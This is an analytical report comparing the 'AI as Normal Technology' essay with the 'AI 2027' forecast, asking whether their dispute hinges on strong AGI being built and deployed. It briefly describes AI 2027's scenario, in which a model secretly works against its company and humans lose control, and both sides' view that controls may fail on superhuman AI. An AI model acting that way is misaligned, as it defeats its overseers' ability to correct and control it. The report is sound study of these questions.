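# Does the dispute between "AI as normal technology" and superintelligence forecasts come down to one question about capability?

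## The two positions and what a single crux would mean

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence will change society much as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades, while people and institutions stay in control of it. Its best-known rival is the forecast that AI companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, and that this will either transform the world within a few years or take it out of human control. The standard statements of both views appeared in April 2025. Their authors debated each other for the rest of that year, and in November they published a joint list of agreements. The list is long enough that the two camps may disagree only about how capable AI will become, with their other disputes following from that.

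### The two documents of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the superintelligence forecast, came first, on 3 April. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company named OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021, in which he foresaw American export controls on AI chips, among other things. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel (Alexander, *Introducing AI 2027*, 2025). His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material to make it readable. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

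OpenBrain trains AI that is good at AI research and uses many thousands of copies to do that research, so progress keeps accelerating. This leads to superintelligence before the end of 2027. The superintelligence then transforms the world. Humans direct that transformation if the superintelligence's makers have managed to give it the goals they intended; otherwise, humans lose control.

The authors break the climb into four milestones, with these dates in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing:

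| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
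| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The two endings branch from one decision. By October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers have inconclusive evidence that their newest model is working against the company, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials must choose whether to stop using the model. Humans lose control in the "race" ending, where the committee continues to use the model, and keep control in the "slowdown" ending, where the committee stops.

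A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 to keep readers from taking the title as a flat prediction explains that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a joint article with the other side, gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they aimed for the most plausible story that so much detail allows, and that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. During 2027, the scenario goes from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything. That speed was roughly their median guess, though they thought progress could plausibly be up to five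 times slower or faster. Showing only that 2027 was too early would therefore not address the mechanism behind that progress.

The scenario contains almost no advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation. They think the slowdown choice is better than the race choice, but they left their own policy proposals for later work.

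The opposing essay appeared on 15 April on the site of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe current AI, make a prediction about the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat the technology. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. They did not write the essay as an answer to the scenario. The Institute's symposium had set their publication date, and the two documents came out within two weeks of each other by coincidence. This partly explains why their arguments so often don't address each other.

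"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies must then build applications, and people and organisations must adopt them and rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own pace. The essay's model is electrification, whose gains hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their plants around the production line. The essay also predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to guess what comes after it. They also leave out military AI because of its classified capabilities and special dynamics. That is a large omission when comparing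 the essay with *AI 2027*, where rivalry between the American and Chinese governments drives much of the plot.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right and address catastrophic risks through resilience, by strengthening society's ability to absorb harms and recover from them. They oppose drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, because such measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

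### The thesis restated, and the exchanges

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that a long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to any effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Individuals, firms, institutions and lawmakers can therefore influence the outcome at many points along the chain, and they need to worry less about how fast the laboratories move. They extend this argument even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, and improving its design does not remove them.

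Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, as if a weak model release were evidence for the essay's position. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that support. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. Taken at face value, this means the dispute does not come down to a question about capability, but whether it can be taken that way depends on what "capability" means.

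The two sides had plenty of chances to find out whether their dispute has a single crux. Kapoor debated both Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo, before Alexander answered the essay for the AI 2027 team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in the summer of 2025. By September, Narayanan had also discussed whether AI progress has a speed limit with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts that progress, in the magazine *Asterisk*. The normal-technology authors count Cotra among those who hold the superintelligence view, but she is not an AI 2027 author, and her concessions in that dialogue do not commit Kokotajlo's team. The guide followed in September. The joint article of November grew out of a two-day workshop in July attended by Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the article's first draft.

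### What a crux is, and how to test for one

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose a couple disagree about buying an old house. She is against it because she thinks the roof needs replacing, and he is for it because he thinks the roof will last another twenty years. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about the roof, then the roof is the crux, and they should hire a surveyor. But if she would refuse anyway because the commute is too long, the roof is a crux only for him, and they could still disagree about the house after a surveyor has settled the question of the roof.

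The same check works on a dispute about AI. Suppose one side conceded the other's claim about capability, and ask whether the rest of the disagreement would end. The check has to run in both directions. If "AI as Normal Technology" conceded that AI will come to outclass people, would it still expect slow diffusion, trust institutions to keep control and prefer resilience? If "AI 2027" conceded that AI will not outclass people, would it still want anyone to slow down? Any topic on which the two sides would still disagree in both cases is a separate disagreement, even if it also involves capability.

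Alexander's reply shows why this needs doing topic by topic. He disputes six theses that he attributes to the essay:

- that people and organisations will take up advanced AI only gradually;
- that firm "speed limits" hold back the progress of AI;
- that superintelligence is either an incoherent idea or something nobody could build;
- that control, meaning limits and oversight from outside the model, is enough without alignment, meaning training that makes an AI's behaviour match human intentions;
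- that we can set aside a category of "speculative" risks;
- that we should not prepare for risks that are not yet close.

The thesis about superintelligence is plainly a claim about how capable AI can get, and the thesis about speed limits is partly one. The others look like disagreements about institutions such as hospitals and ministries, about engineering, and about how to act when nobody knows the odds. Yet the AI Futures Project's reply opens by naming self-improvement as the biggest disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that the other side's claims about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. If that is right, most of the other disagreements also depend on capability, at least for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement is not a crux for them.

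The normal-technology position also has two parts that rest on different arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, separates their case for slow effects on jobs from their case about misuse. The jobs case rests on diffusion. Criminals don't have to wait for an organisation to redesign its workflows, so the misuse case rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the argument about jobs but rejects the one about safety. If a reader can coherently accept only part of the position, a single concession might defeat one part without affecting the other.

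The test is informative only if the concession has a date and doesn't already contain the conclusion. It needs a date because "AI as Normal Technology" makes no claim about the far future, so granting that AI might outclass people in a century wouldn't weaken its argument. The second condition rules out defining "capable AI" as AI that has taken over most jobs. Under that definition, granting that capable AI will exist by 2035 also grants fast diffusion, so the result would only reflect the definition.

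### Three things that "capability" can mean

The two sides hardly disagree about capability in the ordinary sense of the word. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they doubt that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A few paragraphs later, however, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those are also limits on capability, so the passages are consistent only if "capability" has several meanings, and in this debate it has at least three.

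One kind of capability is benchmark skill, measured by scores on standard tests with checkable answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but "AI as Normal Technology" points out that this reveals little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall, which language models excel at.

Another is autonomous competence across all work. The joint article calls this strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) and defines it as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. People switch from talking about test scores to talking about this without noticing. For example, at the time of the essay, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The criteria for that question are exam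 papers in mathematics, physics and computer science, although its name suggests an AI that can do whatever we can.

AI 2027 also infers real-world ability from test results, but more carefully. It starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. That length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person years. They then added an estimate for the gap between METR's tasks and real work to date the arrival of the superhuman coder. Both sides accept that this gap exists but disagree about its size.

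The remaining sense is superiority in strategy: foreseeing events, persuading people, planning, and competing for influence. The debaters describe it in several ways, so this report calls it "strategic capability". It is easy to miss in *AI 2027* because the milestones up to November 2027 concern only AI research, and strategy is included only in the last one, under the phrase "every cognitive task". But the later part of the story depends on it. Alexander writes that AI companies will use superintelligence to get past other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. An AI might do this by out-arguing officials and foreseeing their objections, but not through coding skill. Against such an AI, the many points of leverage in the normal-technology account would be much less useful, because the AI would be persuading the people who control them.

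So it matters which capability one side is supposed to concede. Conceding benchmark skill would settle nothing, because "AI as Normal Technology" already predicts that scores will keep rising. Conceding that strong AGI will be built and deployed within the decade would settle nearly everything, as the normal-technology side grants in the joint article. But this is partly true by definition, because an AI already in use that does virtually all human work more cheaply has little further to spread. Conceding strategic capability would be more informative, because the two sides make opposite predictions about it and no definition guarantees that an AI with superhuman strategic skill would spread quickly, escape control or justify drastic laws.

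## What both sides agree on, and the case for one crux

The best evidence that the dispute has a single crux is a joint article from November 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three of the AI 2027 authors on eleven points. Two of these points together seem to leave only one question open: whether anyone will develop and deploy strong AGI soon.

The article grew out of an attempt to find disagreements at a workshop in July 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held the closed workshop to discuss how far AI could take over the work of improving AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lasted a day and a half and brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Lifland and colleagues recall that the participants looked for near-term questions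 on which they strongly disagreed, and were all surprised to find none. Carlini based his draft of the article on conversations with both sides, at CSET and elsewhere. The five signatories rewrote it several times before Lifland and colleagues published it on 12 November. Alexander and Dean did not sign it, so they are not committed to its claims.

The failed search is weaker evidence for a single crux than it first appears. Both sides have similar expectations for the next few years, so people who asked only about those years would have found little disagreement, however many questions divide the two sides about the 2030s.

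### Agreements about what will happen

Five of the eleven agreements concern what AI will do and when. The case for one crux rests on the two that are conditional. The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will not be one if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI in the near future.

They argue that before strong AGI, a worker whose task is taken over by a machine can usually switch to another. Similarly, if AI takes over one part of research, the remaining parts still limit the overall pace, so research speeds up only modestly. Industries hand over their tasks gradually, as they come to trust the AI and build the workflows it needs. Strong AGI would remove the option of switching because, by definition, it learns and adapts at least as well as the best people, so it would also be better at the new tasks workers moved to.

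In a footnote, the AI 2027 side adds the reservation that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at many jobs to matching them at almost all jobs.

All five signatories think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because they think strong AGI is a long way off. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, only just agree. By November 2025, their median dates for strong AGI had moved later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. They attribute the shift to events since April and to improvements in their timelines model.

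Lifland's median of 2035 means that he gave strong AGI about an even chance of arriving within ten years, while Kokotajlo gave it about the same chance of arriving within five. If the whole dispute is about the probability of strong AGI within a decade, then part of it is a disagreement within the AI 2027 team.

The signatories also agree that AI may still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade, such as booking a flight or filing someone's taxes. An AI can do well on average and still, in rare cases, make mistakes that no human would, so they think AI may still be unusable in 2029 where errors are unacceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). The AI 2027 authors expect someone to fix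 these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

Both sides also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, though known as sceptics, think AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. They think people would still have plenty to do in controlling AI and deciding how to use it. AI 2027 predicts that AI will be comparable to the internet only briefly, and will very quickly become more important than any earlier technology.

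### The benchmark forecast so far

The remaining prediction they share is the easiest to check. The signatories expect AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning it will match or beat human experts across all the tasks in them. They also think it *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 AI will have saturated every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their examples include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions; SWE-Bench, in which an AI must fix real software problems; and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. They extend the claim to all three versions of ARC-AGI, puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for machines. A single system should be able to do all this without being tuned for each task.

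The forecast has until 2028 to come true, but one of the benchmarks it names, SWE-Bench, has become hard to use for checking it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version that AI companies usually report. According to The Decoder's undated article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the full set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model may therefore fail these problems despite solving them correctly, or pass them because it remembers the expected answers. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

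Saturation would not favour either side over the other, because the signatories agree that it is to be expected under both views. Even a very fast climb in scores may not favour AI 2027, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI methods may improve very quickly. They deny that this shows how quickly AI will change the economy.

### What a high score is evidence of

The two sides disagree about how well high benchmark scores predict performance on real work. Narayanan and Kapoor believe existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they provide weak evidence about the real-world qualities they are supposed to measure. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* illustrates the idea with a sudoku race. The race shows who is better at sudoku, but it is an unreliable test of who is smarter.

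AI researchers often rely on this kind of inference. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that people support broad claims about "general reasoning" with scores on graduate-level exam questions, which are limited and potentially misleading evidence. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found some weakness in construct validity in nearly all of them. So the normal-technology side is not alone in this complaint. But a weak test can still be informative, and the review does not show how much less useful an AI will be than its scores imply.

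Psychologists have argued for decades about how to establish that a test is valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers. Borsboom holds that a test of an ability is valid if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask whether a good argument supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Freiesleben prefers the answer of Cronbach and Meehl, who set out a network of predicted relations between an ability and other things, then check whether test scores fit those predictions.

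This last approach makes the disagreement about AI more precise. Suppose SWE-Bench measured the ability to do a software engineer's job. Then an AI with a superhuman score should also be able to work out what a client wants, maintain a large program for years and take over from human engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that these abilities will not follow from the score, so superhuman performance on SWE-Bench would not imply that AI could start replacing engineers. They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 agrees that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST (a set of software tasks that METR uses) as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

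That evidence covers only part of AI research. Toner and colleagues arrange the research on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. Benchmarks existed for engineering and experiments, but in January 2026 they knew of none for the higher rungs. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an AI can decide which research is worth doing, and the AI 2027 forecast also requires that ability. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, as a partial substitute for tests of the top rungs.

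The original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why better benchmarks may not close the gap. The easier a task is to score automatically, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals are paid for. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has right answers. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to score because competent lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure test is to build a product and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. As of April 2025, such studies had generally found that AI helped workers modestly and seldom replaced them.

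Even a benchmark with perfect construct validity would measure only the model. In slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes the language model from a product that uses it, such as an AI code editor, and from what people do with that product. So Narayanan and Kapoor could lose the argument about benchmarks and still keep their prediction of slow economic change.

### Agreements about what to do

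The other six agreements are mostly about policy. The signatories chose measures that they consider sensible whichever side turns out to be right.

| Agreement | What the signatories want | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment | Fund research on it, treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and develop controls that work anyway | The AI 2027 authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman; Narayanan and Kapoor rely on them more |
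| AI must not control critical systems | Keep today's AI from running nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own | The AI 2027 authors might hand over important decisions later, to AI that has rigorously proved safe |
| Transparency and audits help | Make developers disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test AI during and after training, and protect whistleblowers | None stated |
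| Governments need expertise | Track AI's progress and diffusion, evaluate models and coordinate defences | None stated |
| Diffusion is generally good | Help useful AI spread, without forcing it into everything | None stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Watch for one, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents out of the companies quickly | The AI 2027 authors expect automated AI research to bring an explosion of capability; Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks could prevent it |

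Agreement on these measures is weak evidence about whether the dispute has one crux, since people with several separate disagreements could also accept policies that are good in any case. The largest remaining differences, about control and an intelligence explosion, are more suggestive. Both concern AI that has become much more capable than people, as we would expect if capability were the crux.

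### The argument for a single crux

The two conditional agreements make a stronger argument, which a little probability theory can make exact. Let S be the event that someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Let R be a radical break, a change so abrupt that comparisons with electricity or the internet no longer help. Then each side's probability of a radical break is:

P(R) = P(S)P(R|S) + P(not S)P(R|not S)

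Here P(R|S) is the probability of a radical break if S happens, and P(R|not S) is its probability if S does not happen.

The signatories agree that deployed strong AGI would not be normal, so both sides should give P(R|S) a high value. They also agree that AI is normal before strong AGI, so both should give P(R|not S) a low value. If the two sides hold exactly the same values for these conditionals, we can subtract one side's equation from the other's:

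difference in P(R) = [P(R|S) − P(R|not S)] × difference in P(S)

The two sides' whole disagreement about a radical break (R) would then come from their different estimates of P(S).

This would be a crux for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if S happens, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The AI 2027 authors accept that without strong AGI, AI would be a normal technology, though they have a reservation about the period just before strong AGI.

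### Built is not the same as deployed

The weakness in this argument is that S contains two claims. Someone must build strong AGI, and then someone must deploy it:

P(S) = P(built) × P(deployed|built)

Only the first of these looks like a question about capability. An example shows how much depends on the other. Its numbers are invented, and neither side has endorsed them. Narayanan and Kapoor would decline to supply any. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses, with no comparable past events or reliable theory behind them. They object to governments using such estimates, not to forecasting as an academic activity, but they still put no probabilities on their predictions in "AI as Normal Technology".

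Suppose both sides put the probability of a radical break at 0.9 if S happens and 0.05 if it does not. Suppose also that "AI 2027" gives strong AGI a 0.75 chance of being built within the decade, and "AI as Normal Technology" gives it 0.25. If it is built, suppose "AI 2027" gives a 0.8 chance that someone will also deploy it within the decade, perhaps because the most aggressive adopters set the pace, as the AI Futures Project argues. "AI as Normal Technology" would put that chance at 0.2.

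| Position | Built | Deployed, if built | P(S) | P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 authors | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Normal-technology authors | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Normal-technology authors, after conceding "built" | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| AI 2027 authors, after conceding "built" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The two sides' probabilities of a radical break, P(R), differ by about 0.47. If the normal-technology side adopted the other side's probability that strong AGI will be built in time, the gap would fall only to about 0.38, more than four fifths of its original size. Even if the normal-technology side were certain that strong AGI would be built, its P(R) would rise only to 0.22.

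A concession by AI 2027 has a much larger effect. If it adopts 0.25 for "built", its P(R) falls from 0.56 to 0.22, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to about 0.13. AI 2027 expects deployment to follow almost automatically, so its P(R) depends almost entirely on "built". In this example, "built" is nearly a crux for AI 2027 but a minor matter for "AI as Normal Technology". Similarly, in the real debate, self-improvement is a crux only for AI 2027.

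How much settling the capability question would reduce the difference between the two sides depends on what the normal-technology authors believe about deployment. If they gave deployment a 0.5 chance once strong AGI existed, conceding that strong AGI will be built would cut the difference from about 0.40 to 0.19. If they gave it a 0.1 chance, the same concession would only cut the difference from 0.49 to 0.45.

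### Strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings

Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection to treating "built" as a separate step. In the joint article, they call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. They had explained this idea in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and whether an AI does that depends partly on what people allow it to do. For example, medical researchers run experiments on patients, so if society refuses to let AI run large experiments on people, no AI can do the whole job, however capable it is. So testing a system alone in a laboratory could not establish whether it meets OpenAI's definition.

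The example is persuasive for definitions based on doing jobs, but less so for the definition in the joint article, which also mentions learning, adapting and generalising to new situations. We normally say that a surgeon can operate even if no hospital will hire her. Likewise, AI 2027 could say that an AI able to learn any job as fast as the best humans has that ability before anyone gives it a job. The refusal would then affect whether the AI is deployed, but whether it had been "built" would still be a fact about the system.

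But the surgeon learned to operate in a hospital, and the other half of the objection is that strong AGI will also need feedback from use in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that nobody will develop it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. Steve Newman draws the same contrast between the two documents in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In "AI 2027" a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while in "AI as Normal Technology" progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and practical use.

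If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, "built" can mean two things, and whether the dispute has a single crux depends on which is meant. It might mean that a laboratory has a system with all the right abilities that nobody outside has used yet. In that case, conceding that strong AGI gets built leaves most of the disagreement in place, as in the example. Or it might mean that years of use in offices, hospitals and factories have made an AI able to do nearly everything people do. Conceding that strong AGI gets built would then end the disagreement, but only because it would also concede that deployment had already happened.

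The example may understate the case for a single crux, because it holds Narayanan and Kapoor's belief about deployment fixed at 0.2 while changing their belief about building. If a laboratory did produce strong AGI without real-world feedback, they would have learned that they were wrong about how AI improves, and they might start to doubt their expectations about deployment too. They describe the two positions as coherent worldviews whose parts are hard to mix, and add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. To the extent that this is true, conceding the point about building would change their views more than the table suggests.

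However, the two sides may not agree on the conditionals as closely as the argument requires. "AI 2027" describes a company that uses its best AI internally for research before most people know it exists. If "deployed" means available to customers in a product, then "not S" includes this case, and "AI 2027" would give it a much higher chance of ending in a radical break than "AI as Normal Technology" would. If internal use counts as deployment, a company can deploy strong AGI almost as soon as it has built it, but then Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to agree that a radical break will follow within the decade.

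Participants in the CSET workshop ran into the same difficulty. Toner and colleagues report that they still disagreed on an important point even when they assumed that AI could automate most AI research. Some thought such an AI would obviously succeed at many other things, from running companies to persuading people. Others thought it would first need costly new data and adaptation in each field.

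## Whether AI can far exceed people at strategy, forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI good enough to automate research would also outdo people at running companies or winning over officials. They base this doubt on a general argument about what limits human performance, from which they derive testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion. By the autumn of 2026, AI had roughly matched the best human forecasters on the main public tests and had beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' minds. Both results differ somewhat from what they predicted AI would not do.

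### Power, tools and irreducible error

People who expect superintelligence often picture a scale of intelligence with other animals low down, humans higher up and future AI far above. "AI as Normal Technology", in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, objects that intelligence is poorly defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale. It argues that AI's effects depend instead on power, and that technology has long been changing how much power humans have.

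Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to our tools, including AI, rather than our biology. A prehistoric hunter brought to the present could not predict an election, but today's forecasters can make a decent attempt because they have polls, statistics and computers. So an AI has to be compared with people who have tools, and those people keep getting better.

The last step is about how far AI could outperform trained people. In chess it can do so by a wide margin, because a machine that calculates further ahead plays better. But the outcomes of many real tasks depend partly on chance, which creates an "irreducible error" that no forecaster can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit set by this error.

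A standard way to score forecasts makes this claim precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out today, an event has a chance q of happening, and a forecaster gives it the probability p. Her expected score is:

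(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can reduce only the left-hand term, by moving p closer to q. The right-hand term is the irreducible error. If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, which no forecaster can improve on, however intelligent. In these terms, the claim is that trained people forecasting elections already give probabilities close to q.

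The limit can change with new information. Suppose a new poll showed that half of the events with a 0.7 chance really had a 0.9 chance and the other half 0.5. The irreducible error would then fall from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and say they never meant that the limit was fixed. They expect trained people to use the new poll about as well as an AI would.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans and especially teams with simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The passage doesn't define how large a lead would be meaningful, which makes the forecasting prediction hard to score now that AI is competitive.

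### Alexander's reply

Alexander answers the complaint about defining intelligence with a half-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size isn't well defined across species either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot air balloon has negative size if we go by weight. These puzzles matter in a few borderline cases, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Alexander thinks we can likewise say that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even if we can't say whether he was smarter than Einstein, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would be clearly smarter than us.

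This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is meaningless. It doesn't answer the argument from irreducible error, because forecasting accuracy, unlike size, has an upper limit. One of the paper's mock objections is that a human standing on top of a train might be larger than either the human or the train. This is silly as a point about size, but it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and a person with a computer can forecast better than the person alone.

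Alexander agrees that irreducible error sets a limit, but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He doesn't think there is a human level, since the most skilled person in a village will lose to the most skilled person in a city, who will lose to the best in the world, who will lose to someone with better methods. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. By 2010 they would have pointed to individual superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 to teams of them. Evolution never selected our ancestors for skill at forecasting contests, so it would be odd if we had ended up at the maximum. Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, and that people are more plausibly near the limit there than in, say, generating energy.

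Narayanan and Kapoor reply that his objection is one of their own premises. They agree that human performance keeps rising because tools keep improving, and that advances in AI will often raise it further. They doubt only that forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of computation is decisive. They think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with modest software can reach nearly all the achievable accuracy.

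The history Alexander describes fits both views. People with better methods broke every record on his list, as the normal-technology side would expect. To distinguish the two views, we need cases where an AI working alone competes with people who have good tools.

### Who is on the human side

The prediction's meaning depends on how good the humans' tools may be, which is unclear. If the human side is one unaided person, a win for AI would show little. If it is a trained team with simple software, as the original wording suggests, the prediction has a real chance of being wrong. But the guide also counts AI among human tools. A team that can use the latest AI can copy its forecast, so it need never do worse than the AI, and the prediction would be almost impossible to refute. In that case, it would be more useful to ask whether the people add anything to the AI's forecast.

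In one recent experiment, an AI model forecast fundraising results better than any of the human participants. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest in which language models, 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody knew the results, and the projects had launched too late to appear in any model's training data. A perfect ranking would have had a correlation of 1 with the real one, and a random ranking about 0. The humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, which means it put nearly four out of five pairs of projects in the right order. Neither pooling many judgments nor combining humans with AI beat the best model on its own.

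This result counts against the idea that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence about the prediction itself, because the managers came from an online recruitment site and were not trained forecasters, and choosing popular gadgets is very different from forecasting wars and elections.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Start-ups build the best AI forecasters by adding software to ordinary language models that searches for evidence, splits a question into parts and combines several answers. These systems have improved fast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, while superforecasters scored better, at 0.081. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, a bot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551. Metaculus (2026)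 reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

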